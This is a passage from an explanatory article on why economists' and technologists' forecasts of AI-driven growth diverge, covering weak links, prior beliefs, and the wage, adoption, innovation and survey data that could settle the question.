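Their baseline is also about twice the median forecast in the Karger survey. So some economists who expect much better AI do expect more growth, as Cunningham would predict, but far less than Amodei does.

Cunningham's claim describes published forecasts well. A paper that takes the AI of 2023 as given will produce a small growth estimate, and a paper that assumes machines can do everything will usually produce a large one. Karger and colleagues' claim better describes what people believe when they have to consider the same AI. Their survey is better evidence on whether economists would change their minds if AI became very powerful, because the economists surveyed answered almost exactly that question.

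It isn't always clear, however, whether a disagreement is about AI or about economics, and some of the argument is over that question. The weak-links argument, for example, depends both on what AI can do, such as whether a robot can rewire an old house, and on the economic question of how much output suffers if it can't. Coey thinks the gap between the camps comes largely from economists' belief in weak links, but several of the changes Coey proposes to their models are about AI. One would separate ideas about AI from all other ideas, so that AI can speed up its own improvement, and another would let AI change how productive research is. An economist may also expect weak links to last because they doubt that AI will ever do certain jobs.

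Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests a third explanation. The two groups stay far apart even when they have incentives to find common ground, and the article's sceptical author suspects the cause is their starting beliefs rather than their beliefs about AI. An economist who starts from 150 years of 2% growth needs a great deal of evidence to forecast 10%. The economists' written reasons fit this explanation because they rely heavily on the historical record. If it is right, the same news about AI will change the two groups' views by different amounts, and they may keep disagreeing for some time.

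### Evidence that could separate the two views

Anton Shenk's article for AI Frontiers traces the spread of forecasts to three assumptions and proposes data that would test each of them.

| Question | Sceptics' answer | Optimists' answer | Data to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which work can AI automate? | Easy tasks with clear measures of success | Harder and harder tasks as AI scales up | Wages by occupation |
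| Can the economy absorb it? | Regulation, liability and habit slow it down | Profit clears the obstacles | Use of AI in regulated, labour-intensive sectors such as health care |
| Can AI automate innovation? | It helps, but ideas keep getting harder to find | Research grows with computing power instead of headcount | Patents per research dollar, time to a first patent, success rates of clinical trials |

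The first question is about AI, the second is about economics and the third is about both, so the article doesn't take a side between Cunningham and Karger and colleagues. The article is useful because official statistics already cover much of the relevant data. In May 2026, Shenk thought the sceptics were ahead "on points". AI use was below 10% in most sectors, according to Census figures, wage gaps between occupations weren't closing, and scientific productivity hadn't turned upwards.

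Shenk says that if copywriters' wages fall while nurses, teachers and tradespeople keep theirs, Acemoglu is right. But an optimist who thinks AI will automate easy tasks before hard ones would expect the same pattern in the early years. Wages would distinguish the two views only later, when nurses' pay either comes under pressure or doesn't.

The adoption test better separates what AI can do from what firms do with it. If AI reads scans better than most radiologists and hospitals still barely use it in 2030, the obstacle is economic. The evidence on the innovation test has probably changed since May, given the wave of mathematical results described earlier. But mathematics doesn't require laboratories or patients, and the indicators Shenk lists for drugs and patents will take years to change.

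Better measures of AI itself would also help. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* argues that AI's economic impact is unclear largely because the usual benchmarks don't resemble economic work, and it introduces tests based on how people in the US use language models on the job. If AI did well on such tests but output barely grew, it would be much harder to blame weak AI for slow growth. Good scores wouldn't show that firms had adopted AI, so economists would also need data on its use.

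The most direct test is to keep surveying the same economists. The February LEAP round already supports Karger and colleagues, because economists who assigned a higher probability to rapid progress gave much the same growth forecasts. Future rounds could separate cognitive work from robotics and add a scenario well beyond "rapid", in which machines do all work more cheaply than people and firms are free to use them. If economists still forecast 4% growth in that scenario, they would be rejecting their own profession's growth models. If they forecast 20%, Cunningham would have been right about most of the gap.
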